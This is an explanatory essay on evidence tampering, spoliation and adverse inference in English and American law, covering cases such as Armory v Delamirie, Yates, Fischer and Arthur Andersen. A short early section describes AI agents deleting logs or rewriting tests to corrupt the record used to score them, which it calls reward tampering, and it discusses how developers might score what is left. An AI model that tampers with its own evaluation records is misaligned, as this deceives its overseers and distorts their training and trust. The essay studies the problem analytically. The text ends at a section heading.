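# Evidence tampering, spoliation and adverse inference, and what they suggest for AI agents that corrupt their own records

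## What evidence tampering and spoliation are

Evidence tampering is the destruction, alteration, hiding or fabrication of evidence to affect an investigation or a court case. Spoliation is the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party to a lawsuit had a duty to keep. A single act, such as shredding a file, can be both. Tampering is a crime. In a civil suit, a court may infer that missing evidence was unfavorable to the party responsible for its absence. This is called an adverse inference. American courts have developed the doctrine furthest, though its best-known case is English.

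### Armory v Delamirie

In 1722 a chimney sweeper's boy named Armory sued the goldsmith Paul de Lamerie, whose name the law report misspells as Delamirie, in the Court of King's Bench. The boy had found a jewel and taken it to de Lamerie's shop to learn what it was. An apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones and called to his master that it came to three halfpence. The master offered the boy the money. The boy refused and asked for his jewel back, and the apprentice handed him the empty socket.

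The report, which Persey reprints in *Desert island judgments*, records three rulings by Chief Justice Pratt. The first two were that the finder of a jewel has a right to it against everyone but the true owner, and that a master answers for his apprentice. The third concerned damages. Nobody in court could say what the stones were worth, because de Lamerie had not produced them. Several tradesmen testified to the price of a jewel "of the finest water" (the best grade) that would fit the socket. Pratt told the jury that unless de Lamerie produced the jewel and showed it to be of lower quality, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best jewels, which they did.

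The presumption covered only the quality of the stones, because the socket still fixed their size. De Lamerie could have settled the question of quality by producing the jewel. His failure to do so suggests that the stones were good, but it hardly proves that they were the finest, and the boy may well have recovered more than he lost. Pratt's direction put the risk of that error on de Lamerie.

English judges still reason this way. In *Indian Oil Corporation v Greenstone Shipping SA* (1988), shipowners' oil had mixed inseparably with oil belonging to the receivers of the cargo, and the judge, Staughton, called the analogy with *Armory* "striking". He held that a wrongdoer who prevents the innocent party from proving how much the wrongdoer took is liable to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances. Persey sees a similar rationale in the duty of candour in judicial review, under which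 English courts expect public authorities to disclose relevant information openly.

### The maxim

Lawyers associate *Armory* with a Latin maxim, *omnia praesumuntur contra spoliatorem*, which the British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Spoliation of Evidence* (2004) translates as "all things are presumed against the wrongdoer". The Institute traces the maxim to Roman law and finds the rule in England a century before *Armory*, in *R. v. Arundel* (1617). The deeds to some land had disappeared, and the court strongly suspected that people through whom the defendants claimed the land had suppressed them. The court let the King hold the land until the defendants produced the deeds.

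The phrase "all things" goes too far if taken literally, and judges disagreed about how much to presume. In 1718 a chief justice was ready to read a lease against the woman who refused to produce it, because she could easily have corrected him if he was wrong. In 1826 Lord Eldon thought it might be "going a great length" to assume that a destroyed document contained exactly what the opponent alleged, and he followed the earlier cases only because he felt bound by them.

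Sir John Romilly gave a more usable version in *Gray v. Haig* (1854), where a party had destroyed account books while suing over the transactions they recorded. Romilly presumed everything most unfavorable to that party that was consistent with the facts admitted or proved. The presumption was rebuttable, meaning that the court would take the fact as true unless that party disproved it. He had been lenient that same year with a man who burned or otherwise got rid of his partnership's books more than twenty years after the business closed and several years before anyone sued.

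### Destroying, altering, withholding and fabricating

A party can corrupt evidence in four ways. It can destroy evidence (shredding a contract), alter it (changing the date on an invoice), withhold it (leaving a letter in a drawer when the other side asks for it) or fabricate it (writing a receipt for a payment that nobody made).

"Tampering" usually covers several kinds of act. Sanchirico's *Evidence Tampering* (2004) starts from the idea that events naturally leave traces, which it calls natural evidentiary "emissions". A tamperer may add to these traces, by forging a document or lying to the court, or subtract from them, by destroying a document or bribing a witness not to testify. Sanchirico even counts preventing a document from being created as tampering. He concedes that current law does not punish everything on his list, and that the line between tampering and legitimately producing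 evidence is fine, if it exists at all.

"Spoliation" is narrower than "evidence tampering". Sanchirico notes that it most often means destroying or altering documents, but definitions vary. The British Columbia Law Institute uses a dictionary definition that includes concealment. In *West v. The Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1999), a US federal appeals court included the failure to preserve property for another's use as evidence. Dropkin (2002) points out that the term can be limited to intentional destruction, but that courts use it more broadly. None of these definitions mentions fabrication.

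Under the strictest definition, *Armory* is not a spoliation case, because according to the report de Lamerie failed to produce the stones, and there is no mention of anyone destroying them. The difference matters in practice because a judge can order a party to hand over a withheld letter and penalize refusal, but can't restore a shredded one. *Missing Evidence* (Nance, 1991) nevertheless groups withheld and destroyed evidence together as "suppressed", whatever the party's state of mind, because in both cases the court lacks information that one side had.

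Fabrication leaves no such gap, but it can still count against the fabricator. Maguire and Vincent's *Admissions Implied from Spoliation or Related Conduct* (1935) lists it with perjury and witness intimidation as conduct that may amount to an implied admission, meaning that an observer infers from it something the party never meant to concede.

People also throw things away all the time for ordinary reasons. The British Columbia Law Institute quotes an American judge's remark that "almost everything is evidence of something." His point was that people must still be able to destroy some of it safely. Spoliation therefore depends on a duty to preserve evidence, which arises once litigation is under way or reasonably foreseeable. After that point, even useful acts can cause trouble, as when an expert takes a machine apart to write a report on it and may leave the other side's expert with nothing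 to examine.

### How a court decides what happened

In an American trial, the factfinder (the jury, or the judge if there is no jury) depends on the parties to gather and present the evidence. Nance observes that each party has a strong incentive to filter out whatever hurts its case. The main counterweight is discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, which works only if the evidence still exists. California Courts' *Discovery in civil cases* explains that discovery allows each side to get information and evidence from the other side and from third persons.

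The burden of proof is the duty to prove a fact, and it decides who loses when the evidence is even. In a civil case it usually lies on the plaintiff, the party who sues. Armory therefore had to prove what his stones were worth. Without Pratt's direction he would have struggled to do so, because the goldsmith's shop had made their value impossible to prove, and de Lamerie would have benefited. Destroying evidence is most attractive to the party without the burden, because missing evidence then weakens the opponent's proof.

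The standard of proof is how sure the factfinder must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards and explained them as ways of dividing the risk of a mistake:

- **Preponderance of the evidence** means more likely than not. It governs the typical dispute over money, and the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally.
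- **Clear and convincing evidence** is an intermediate standard for cases with more at stake than money. Some jurisdictions use it for civil claims of fraud or other near-criminal wrongdoing, because a mistaken finding would damage the defendant's reputation.
- **Beyond a reasonable doubt** is the criminal standard, under which society takes almost the whole risk of error on itself and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

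The Court acknowledged that it had no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand these phrases. It guessed that jurors understand the difference between the two extremes better than they do the middle standard.

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) that preponderance remains the default standard of proof in American civil cases. Workers claiming overtime pay had asked the Court to hold their employer to the clear and convincing standard, partly because employers control much of the relevant evidence. The Court unanimously refused, so a party does not face a higher standard of proof merely because it holds the records.

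A party who tampers with evidence in a civil suit may face a criminal charge, a remedy inside the suit, or both. Only the government can bring the charge, which it does in a separate case under statutes such as those on obstruction of justice, and it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. According to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*, the sentence may include prison, a fine paid to the government and restitution to victims. In the civil suit, the judge can respond to missing evidence by changing how the case proceeds, for instance by telling the jury what to presume. Such an instruction may decide who wins the suit, but it doesn't send anyone to prison.

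Punishment is a poor substitute for that kind of help, because a fine gives the opposing litigant no direct relief. When a Washington court suggested that a substantial fine for contempt was a sufficient answer to an attempt to suppress testimony, Maguire and Vincent asked why it showed no concern for "the offended pocketbook of the opposing litigant". Prosecution may also be unlikely. The British Columbia Law Institute reports that prosecutors in Canada almost never lay charges over such misconduct in civil proceedings.

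### Accuracy, repair and deterrence

A response to corrupted evidence can have three aims. The first is accuracy, which means bringing the factfinder as close as possible to the finding it would have made with the evidence intact. The second is to remedy the harm to the opponent, who has lost a means of proof. The third is to deter other parties from corrupting evidence.

Courts and scholars give slightly different lists of purposes. The British Columbia Law Institute lists punishment where others list deterrence, and the appeals court in *West* added that a sanction should place the risk of an erroneous judgment on whoever wrongfully created it, as Pratt had done to de Lamerie. They also disagree about which purposes matter most. Nance leans toward explaining the regulation of proof by how it serves accuracy. Sanchirico thinks scholars have focused too much on discovering the past and too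 little on how trials shape conduct before any dispute arises. On his approach, a manufacturer's ability to shred its design memos is a problem largely because it gives the manufacturer less reason to design a safe product.

The facts of *West* show how these aims differ. Ronald West, who ran an auto body shop in Poughkeepsie, New York, tried in 1991 to mount two 16-inch tires on 16.5-inch rims. One tire held air, but the other exploded and injured him. He sued Goodyear, which had made the tire, and Budd, which had made the rim. The companies argued that West had grossly overinflated the tires, and they would have used the surviving wheel, still inflated, to prove it. But a law firm working for West had photographed that wheel and deflated it without telling either company. One of the firm's lawyers said he had been afraid it would explode. West also sold his compressor and tire-mounting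 machine shortly before a scheduled inspection, and the buyer left them outdoors over a winter.

The trial judge dismissed the whole suit, but the appeals court thought this too harsh. It proposed that the judge instead tell the jury to presume that the wheel was overinflated and the machines were faulty, and bar West's widow, who had taken over the suit, from offering evidence on those points.

Dismissal is the stronger deterrent because the spoliator loses everything, but it also ends the case before anyone has decided whether the companies were negligent. The presumptions compensate the companies for their loss and may overcompensate them, because an intact wheel might have shown a normal pressure. A court interested only in accuracy might hesitate over both measures. It might instead let the jury hear all the remaining evidence, including the widow's, and decide what the deflation suggested.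 If the lawyer's fear was genuine, the deflation involved little misconduct to deter, though the companies lost just as much by it.

### The question for AI agents

A similar problem arises with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by writing and running code. Developers score an agent's work from a record of it, such as logs, test results and the files it leaves behind. They may use the score to train the agent further or to decide how far to rely on it. Sometimes the agent can corrupt that record. It may delete a log or rewrite a test that its work would have failed. Where the score serves as a training reward, corrupting the record is a form of reward tampering. Like Armory with his empty socket, the developer then has only part of the evidence. The developer could score whatever is left, assume that the missing part was as bad as the rest of the record allows,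 or impose a fixed penalty whatever the missing part contained. The choice affects how accurate the score is and, in training, what the agent learns to do.

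## The criminal offences of destroying or altering evidence

Criminal law punishes people for tampering with evidence whatever the evidence would have shown. A prosecutor who charges someone with shredding a letter does not have to prove that the letter mattered to the investigation. Modern Federal Jury Instructions' *Destruction or Alteration of Evidence in Federal Investigation*, a guide for judges on explaining the law to juries, gives one court's reason: such a requirement "would reward a defendant for successfully destroying potential evidence." The prosecutor must instead prove the act, the kind of item affected, the defendant's state of mind and the act's connection to an official inquiry.

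Congress passed the two main American statutes, sections 1519 and 1512(c) of the federal criminal code, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The energy company Enron had just collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded large numbers of documents about it. The existing version of section 1512 punished anyone who corruptly persuaded another person to destroy documents, but not someone who destroyed them personally. Both new provisions cover people who destroy documents themselves, and both carry up to 20 years in prison.

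### The act

Section 1519 applies to a person who alters, destroys, mutilates, conceals, covers up or falsifies a record, or makes a false entry in one. Section 1512(c)(1) covers only altering, destroying, mutilating and concealing.

A person can falsify a record by altering an existing document or by writing a new report that knowingly leaves out a material fact. A defendant can answer the charge by showing that the report was literally true. Many of the early prosecutions under section 1519 were for false incident reports that police and prison officers had written to hide their use of excessive force, not for corporate fraud.

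Concealment can be hard to prove. In *United States v. Katakis* (2015), the defendant had moved ten damaging emails from an inbox to the deleted items folder. Prosecutors argued that this concealed the emails because they were no longer in their usual place. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, disagreed, because any competent investigator who found nothing in the inbox would look in the deleted items next. The Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction last updated in August 2026, still cites *Katakis* for the rule that section 1519 requires the defendant to have actually altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified something, not just intended to. Section 1512(c), by contrast, expressly covers attempts.

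Section 1512(c)(2) has the widest wording. It applies to anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding", which includes a federal court case, a grand jury's inquiry into whether to bring charges, and a proceeding before Congress. Prosecutors took this to cover every kind of corrupt obstruction, whether or not it involved evidence. They used it against people who broke into the Capitol on January 6, 2021, while Congress was certifying the result of the presidential election. *Supreme Court Rules in Fischer v. U.S* (Pompilio, 2024) reports at least 355 such cases.

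One of the defendants, Joseph Fischer, had allegedly entered the building and scuffled with police. He argued that the provision concerned tampering with evidence, which prosecutors did not accuse him of. The Supreme Court adopted his reading by six votes to three in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts compared the statute to a zoo sign telling visitors not to "pet, feed, yell or throw objects at the animals, or otherwise disturb them." A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it, but he hasn't broken the rule, because the examples on the sign all involve harassing the animals directly. The examples in section 1512(c)(1) all involve damaging or hiding evidence, so "otherwise" in the next line means other ways of doing that.

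Roberts also argued that if (c)(2) covered all obstruction, Congress would have had no reason to write (c)(1). Many other statutes, and their lighter sentences, would also lose their purpose. For example, harassing a witness into staying away carries up to three years, but the government's reading would have allowed prosecutors to seek 20. The three dissenters replied that "otherwise" can simply mean "by other means", which makes (c)(1) and (c)(2) separate prohibitions. Roberts conceded that the words could literally be read the government's way, but he argued that Congress was unlikely to have put a ban on all obstruction in the second half of a subsection meant to close a gap in the law on shredding.

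On this reading, section 1512(c)(2) still covers the creation of false evidence, as when a defendant sent someone a forged court order. It also covers interference with things that are not objects, such as intangible information or a witness's testimony. The Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether the charge against Fischer could survive under the narrower test. The question lost most of its practical importance for the Capitol cases because President Trump pardoned nearly all of the defendants in January 2025.

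### The object

Section 1519 applies to "any record, document, or tangible object". In 2007 an officer inspecting a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico found 72 red grouper that seemed to be under the legal minimum of 20 inches. He told the captain, John Yates, to keep them apart from the rest of the catch and bring them back to port. Yates had a crewman throw them overboard and replace them with other fish. A jury convicted Yates under section 1519, and the judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail.

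The Supreme Court overturned that conviction in 2015 by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote for herself and three others that a "tangible object" in this statute is one that people use to record or preserve information, such as a logbook or a hard drive, which excludes fish. She relied on the section's title, which mentions only records, and on the surrounding words. "Tangible object" comes after "record" and "document", and two of the verbs, "falsifies" and "makes a false entry in", fit documents much better than fish. She also thought that a broader reading would make section 1512(c)(1) redundant, and that a court in doubt should choose the reading more favorable to the accused. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote on similar but narrower grounds.

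Justice Kagan's dissent in *Yates v. United States* (2015) pointed out that a fish is a tangible object, citing Dr. Seuss's *One Fish Two Fish Red Fish Blue Fish*. Courts had read the same or similar words in other statutes to cover guns, drugs, cattle and a stone wall. She accepted that records and documents both preserve information, but argued that in a law about obstructing investigations it matters more that they can serve as evidence, as fish can. In her view, a fisherman who dumps the catch is as much to blame as one who shreds the catch log. She also found an inconsistency in Ginsburg's opinion, which read "object" narrowly in this statute but depended on giving the word its full ordinary meaning in section 1512(c)(1), which Congress had passed in the same act.

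Kagan's argument about the wording is stronger. She attributed the result to her colleagues' worry about a 20-year maximum sentence for tampering with any physical object, and Ginsburg's emphasis on the penalties supports her. The decision has odd consequences. Kagan listed earlier cases that section 1519 would no longer cover, including one in which a man burned a body to hinder a murder investigation and another in which the defendants altered a cement mixer after a worker lost his fingers in it. Prosecutors can still use section 1512(c)(1) when the evidence is a knife or a body, but only if they can show that the defendant had an official proceeding in mind.

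### The state of mind

Under section 1519 the defendant must have acted knowingly, which excludes ignorance, mistake, accident and carelessness. The defendant must also have intended to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation or administration of some matter. This need not have been the only or main purpose, but the Ninth Circuit tells juries that it must have been a "substantial" one. A clerk who shreds a file partly to save space and partly to frustrate an auditor can therefore be guilty.

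Honest reliance on a lawyer can be a defence, because it suggests that the defendant had no such purpose. Modern Federal Jury Instructions describes a case in which prosecutors accused a drug company's own lawyer of writing false letters to the Food and Drug Administration. A judge in Maryland dismissed the indictment because the prosecutor had misled the grand jury about this defence.

Section 1512(c) adds the word "corruptly", which Congress never defined. The leading discussion of the word comes from the prosecution of Arthur Andersen, which began before the 2002 statutes existed. Prosecutors therefore had to charge the firm under the older provision on persuading others to destroy documents.

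In August 2001 an Enron accountant warned Michael Odom, a partner at Andersen, that trouble was coming, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, opened an informal inquiry. On October 9 Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day Odom urged 89 employees, ten of whom worked on Enron, to follow the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. He added that if they destroyed something under the policy and someone sued the next day, "that's great". Temple and others repeated the reminder over the following two weeks. Employees then destroyed large numbers of paper and electronic documents. They stopped only in November, after the SEC served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents.

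A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), in an opinion by Chief Justice Rehnquist. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if the firm honestly and sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. At the government's urging, the judge had also dropped "dishonestly" from the usual definition of "corruptly" and added "impede", so jurors could convict if Andersen intended only to impede the government's fact-finding. That definition would cover anyone who innocently persuades another person to withhold information from the government. Rehnquist held that "knowingly" and "corruptly" together require consciousness of wrongdoing.

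The reversal did not clear Andersen, since a properly instructed jury might have convicted the firm on the same evidence. Prosecutors did not retry the firm, which by then had almost ceased to exist.

### The link to a proceeding

A person may destroy evidence before any case exists, or do something that could affect a case only through an unlikely chain of events. The law therefore needs a rule about how closely the act must relate to an official proceeding.

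In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), the Supreme Court required a close link between the act and a judicial proceeding under section 1503, an older obstruction statute. Robert Aguilar, a federal judge, had spoken to the judge handling a convicted union officer's case after two acquaintances approached him on the officer's behalf. When a grand jury began to investigate attempts to influence that case, Aguilar lied to two FBI agents about his involvement. He knew that a grand jury was meeting, but prosecutors had not shown that it had called the agents to testify or that he expected them to pass on what he told them. The majority held that an act must have a relationship "in time, causation, or logic" with the judicial proceeding, and must have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with it. A lie to an investigator who may never testify does not meet this test, known as the nexus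 requirement, whereas a lie told directly to the grand jury does, because the jurors are almost certain to consider it.

Justice Scalia objected that the statute punished anyone who "endeavors" to obstruct justice, and that an unlikely attempt is still an attempt. The majority answered with the example of a suspect who knows of an investigation and lies to his wife about where he was, thinking that an FBI agent might interview her and that she might repeat the story. He intends to obstruct justice, but his guilt under the statute is much less clear. The majority said the word "endeavors" still had a use because it covered attempts that were likely to work when the defendant made them but then failed, such as lying to a witness under subpoena whom the court never calls.

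*Arthur Andersen* extended the requirement to section 1512. The section provides that an official proceeding "need not be pending or about to be instituted", and the government took this to mean that a defendant need not have any particular proceeding in mind. Rehnquist replied that the proceeding need not have started but must at least be foreseen. A person who persuades others to shred documents acts corruptly only if he has in mind a particular official proceeding in which the documents might matter. In *Fischer*, the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that section 1512(c) also requires some such link, but did not decide the point.

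Section 1519 is much looser. It covers any "matter within the jurisdiction" of a federal department or agency, as well as bankruptcy cases, and applies to acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. Modern Federal Jury Instructions reports that the courts agree that the nexus requirement does not apply. The investigation need not exist yet, and the defendant need not know it would be federal. A prison officer who falsifies a report to mislead the local sheriff can therefore be guilty if the matter falls within the FBI's jurisdiction. An agency's inspection of its own office also counts. In one case, the head of a Homeland Security office learned which files internal inspectors would look at and told his agents to fill the gaps with false reports.

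The two statutes therefore apply in different situations. Kagan noted that an FBI investigation is a "matter" under section 1519 but not an "official proceeding" under section 1512(c). A federal lawsuit between two private parties is an official proceeding, but section 1519 does not ordinarily apply to it, because a court is not a department or agency. A company that destroys evidence to win such a lawsuit is thus more likely to be charged under section 1512(c)(1).

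### Routine deletion under a retention policy

Most large organisations have a document retention policy, which sets how long to keep each type of record before destroying it. A company might delete ordinary emails after 90 days and keep tax records for seven years. Organisations destroy old records because storage costs money, old files clutter searches, and some files contain private information.

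Document retention policies also keep documents from people who might later want to use them, and nobody has a general duty to store evidence for a future opponent. Rehnquist accepted this purpose. He wrote that under ordinary circumstances a manager does nothing wrong by telling employees to comply with a valid policy, even if it was created partly to keep information from others, including the government.

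The same deletion becomes a crime when someone does it, or orders it, to keep evidence from an inquiry. Suppose the company's lawyer learns that a regulator is likely to investigate its prices. If the system then deletes the sales team's emails on schedule because no one thought to stop it, the company has been careless but has not knowingly destroyed evidence. It may still face consequences in a civil suit, where the duty to preserve evidence applies. If a manager who has heard the news tells the sales team to "catch up" on a deletion policy that everyone had ignored for years, the policy offers little protection, because it no longer explains why the emails are being deleted now. The manager's timing and choice of files become evidence of purpose.

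Andersen's shredding is a borderline case of this kind under the old law, because prosecutors had to prove that the people giving the reminders had a particular proceeding in mind and knew they were doing wrong. Section 1519 would make a similar prosecution easier. An employee who knowingly shreds files in contemplation of an SEC inquiry, intending to hinder it, commits the offence even without acting "corruptly". Chase, in *To Shred or Not to Shred*, therefore warned that businesses with a poorly designed or badly run retention policy could violate the obstruction laws or lose the protection that a sound policy gives.

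### The Model Penal Code, Texas and England

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 for states to copy. Section 241.7 makes tampering with physical evidence a misdemeanor, punishable under the Code by at most a year in jail. The offender must believe that an official proceeding or investigation is under way or about to begin. They must also either alter, destroy, conceal or remove a "record, document or thing" in order to impair its truth or availability, or make or use something false in order to mislead an official. According to the drafters' commentary, the section covers any physical object. Kagan writes that more than 15 states have laws based on it, and that courts there have applied them to cocaine, a bicycle and deer antlers.

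Texas follows this model but punishes the offence far more heavily. Section 37.09 of its penal code applies to someone who destroys evidence knowing that an investigation or proceeding is pending, or who destroys evidence of an offence they know has been committed, even before any investigation starts. The usual maximum sentence is ten years, or 20 if the evidence is a human corpse. The section exempts concealing privileged documents, such as letters between a client and a lawyer, which the law allows people to withhold.

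In English law, perverting the course of justice is a common-law offence, developed by judges rather than created by statute. It covers any act that tends to pervert the course of public justice and that the defendant intends to have that effect. In *R v Vreones* (1891), the defendant tampered with samples of a wheat cargo that arbitrators were due to examine. The arbitrators never used the samples, but the court upheld the conviction because he had done everything he could to mislead them. In *R v Rafique* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that a person could commit the offence by disposing of evidence of a possible crime before the police had begun to investigate. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

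| Law | Act | Object | State of mind | Link to a proceeding | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1519 | Altering, destroying, hiding or falsifying | Records, documents and objects that store information | Knowing, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence | Any federal agency matter or bankruptcy case, even if only contemplated | 20 years |
| Section 1512(c)(1) | Altering, destroying, mutilating or concealing, or attempting to | Any record, document or other object | Corrupt, with intent to impair the evidence | An official proceeding, which need not be pending | 20 years |
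| Model Penal Code 241.7 | Altering, destroying, concealing, removing or fabricating | Any record, document or thing | Purpose to impair the evidence or mislead an official | The offender believes one is pending or about to begin | 1 year |
| Texas 37.09 | Altering, destroying, concealing or fabricating | Any record, document or thing | Knowledge, with intent to impair the evidence or affect the outcome | The offender knows one is pending, or knows of an offence | 10 years |
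| English common law | Any act tending to pervert the course of justice | No limit | Intent to pervert the course of justice | Proceedings or an investigation, including some that have yet to begin | Life |

These laws differ most in the penalty and in how they treat acts before an investigation begins. Under the Model Penal Code, the test is what the offender believed, so a person who wrongly thinks the police are on their way can be guilty. That makes sense if the point is to punish the attempt to deceive. Section 1519 comes close to the same result with the word "contemplation".

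### Tampering and lawful influence

People often try to influence official decisions, and most of the ways they do it are legal. A company writes to a regulator to explain why its merger would lower prices, protesters gather outside a hearing, or a defendant's lawyer hires the most persuasive expert available. All of them want to change the outcome, and some would be happy if the decision-maker never heard the other side's best point.

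Such people are not guilty, because each case lacks a different element of the offence. The person who wrote to the regulator intended to "influence" a federal matter, which satisfies the intent requirement of section 1519, but falsified nothing as long as the letter is literally true. An office worker who deletes a harmless-looking email has destroyed a record but does not intend to obstruct anyone. The suspect who lies to his wife does intend to obstruct, but under *Aguilar* the lie is too remote from the grand jury.

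A defendant's state of mind matters most when the act is ambiguous. Rehnquist pointed out that even persuading someone to withhold testimony from the government can be innocent, as when a mother suggests that her son use his right not to incriminate himself. Her advice may well deprive prosecutors of evidence, but the law allows both the advice and the silence, and she has no reason to think she is doing wrong.

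In *Fischer*, the Supreme Court also worried about how to distinguish lobbyists and protesters from people who destroy evidence. Under the government's reading of section 1512(c)(2), a lobbyist who "corruptly" influenced an official proceeding could have faced 20 years in prison, and the government's lawyer admitted at the hearing that a peaceful protester could conceivably be charged too. Almost the only thing separating them from someone who shreds documents would have been the word "corruptly", which had no firm definition. The majority required harm to the evidence, or an attempt at it, which is easier to recognize. A protest, for example, may change how a legislator votes without altering the documents the legislator is considering.

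The offences of destroying or altering evidence do not cover some serious misconduct. Someone who bribes or threatens a juror, for example, corrupts the decision without damaging or altering any exhibit. Other statutes cover that conduct and set their own penalties.

### The objection that section 1519 is too broad

Critics of section 1519 object that the government has to prove too little for a crime with a 20-year maximum sentence. It need not show that the evidence was important, that an investigation had begun, or that the defendant knew the investigation would be federal. A false line in a report to a minor agency carries the same maximum as the destruction of a bank's accounts. It is also unclear how many charges prosecutors can bring. Courts have let them combine several false documents in one count, but prosecutors could apparently also charge each document separately.

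An unusual group of these critics filed briefs in *Yates*. SCOTUSblog's record of the filings, *Yates v. United States*, lists briefs from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, the libertarian Cato Institute and eighteen professors of criminal law. Michael Oxley, the former congressman whose name is on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, also filed one.

Kagan voted to uphold the conviction but agreed with much of the complaint. She called section 1519 "a bad law", with penalties so high that they give prosecutors too much leverage and judges too much discretion. But she argued that Congress had to repair it, and that courts should not do so by reading the word "object" to exclude fish.

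One answer to the objection is that the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant meant to obstruct, which rules out most clumsy or ignorant record-keeping. Defendants have often argued that the statute is unconstitutionally vague, but none had succeeded by 2022. The law sets no minimum sentence, so a judge can match the punishment to the offence, as Yates's 30-day sentence suggests. A broad law can also reach people who tamper in ways that no legislator thought of.

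The number of prosecutions is small. TRAC's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, a statistics page from a research group that tracks federal enforcement, showed 12 prosecutions under section 1519 in fiscal year 2025, with data through March 2025. The fiscal year began in October 2024, so the figure probably covers about half of it, and it may omit cases in which section 1519 was a secondary charge. The low count suggests restraint, but it does not fully answer Kagan's point about leverage, because a prosecutor who threatens a charge with a 20-year maximum may get a guilty plea to something else, and the threat would never appear in the count. Whether heavy sentences reduce tampering is a separate question, and a higher maximum does little if few people expect to be caught.

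Narrower wording would also have a drawback. If Congress required proof that the lost evidence was important, the people who destroyed evidence most thoroughly would benefit most. A lower maximum sentence, or separate grades for minor and serious tampering, would address the complaint about punishment without creating that problem.

### Silence and lost evidence in criminal trials

A civil court may hold missing evidence against the party responsible for its absence. In criminal trials, the U.S. Constitution restricts this when the missing evidence is the accused's own testimony, and gives the accused only limited help when the state has lost evidence.

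The Fifth Amendment provides that no one can be compelled in a criminal case to be a witness against himself. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the state had tried Eddie Dean Griffin for murdering a woman. Witnesses had seen him with her on the evening of her death, and he did not testify. California law then allowed the judge to tell jurors that they could treat a defendant's failure to deny or explain facts he could be expected to know about as a sign that the evidence against him was true. The prosecutor told the jurors that the dead woman could not give her side of the story and that the defendant would not.

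The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Douglas called comment on a defendant's silence a penalty for using a constitutional privilege, because it makes the privilege "costly". The dissenters thought that jurors would notice the silence anyway, and that careful guidance from the judge might harm the defendant less than leaving them to speculate. They were probably right that jurors notice. But even if guilty defendants stay silent more often than innocent ones, the privilege gives little protection if using it counts as evidence of guilt. The rule protects only silence, so a prosecutor may still tell the jury that the accused burned the files.

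In civil cases, the Court allows adverse inferences from silence that it forbids in criminal trials. Nicholas Palmigiano, a prisoner in Rhode Island, faced a disciplinary charge of inciting a disturbance. Officials told him that he could stay silent but that they could hold his silence against him. He stayed silent and received 30 days in punitive segregation. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) the Court upheld this, and observed that the Fifth Amendment does not forbid adverse inferences against parties to civil actions who refuse to testify in response to evidence against them. Prison discipline is not a criminal prosecution, and under the state's rules silence alone could not prove the charge. If a businessman refuses to answer questions about a missing ledger in a civil case, the jury may therefore draw a conclusion from his refusal.

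In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a jury draw inferences from a defendant's failure to testify, but the jury may not convict on such an inference alone.

When the police lose evidence, the accused has to prove more than the loss. In 1983 a man abducted and molested a ten-year-old boy in Tucson, Arizona. The boy picked Larry Youngblood out of photographs, but Youngblood said the boy had the wrong man. The police had collected the boy's clothes but had not refrigerated them, and the semen stains decayed before anyone could test them properly. Experts testified at the trial that timely tests might have cleared Youngblood completely. The judge told the jurors that if they found the state had lost or destroyed evidence, they could infer that the truth was against the state's interest, but they still convicted him.

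*Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) upheld the conviction. The Court held that police who fail to preserve evidence that was only potentially useful do not deny the accused a fair trial unless they acted in bad faith. The majority did not want to oblige the police to keep everything that might matter. It also thought that a court can infer something about the lost evidence from bad faith, since police who destroy an item on purpose, unlike careless police, show that they thought it could help the accused. A stricter rule applies where the state still has evidence favorable to the accused and withholds it. If the evidence was important enough to have affected the result, the conviction cannot stand, whatever the prosecutor's motives.

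Justice Blackmun wrote in dissent that a trial can be just as unfair when the police lose crucial evidence through incompetence. The later history of the case supports him. In 2000 a laboratory tested a surviving swab with newer DNA methods and found that Youngblood was innocent. The DNA later led investigators to another man, who was convicted in 2002.

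## What must be shown before a civil court acts

In a civil case, a party whose opponent has lost evidence can get more help than Larry Youngblood did, but has several things to prove first. For emails, text messages and other electronic information, American federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The current version took effect in December 2015. Its text, which e-Discovery Team reprints with the drafters' notes, sets three conditions for every case:

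1. A party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or in prospect.
2. The information is gone because that party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Further discovery cannot restore or replace it.

A judge who finds all three can act on either of two grounds. If the loss prejudiced the opponent, meaning it damaged the opponent's ability to argue its case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". If the party that lost the information intended to deprive the opponent of its use in the litigation, the judge may go further and presume that the information was unfavorable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

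### The duty to preserve

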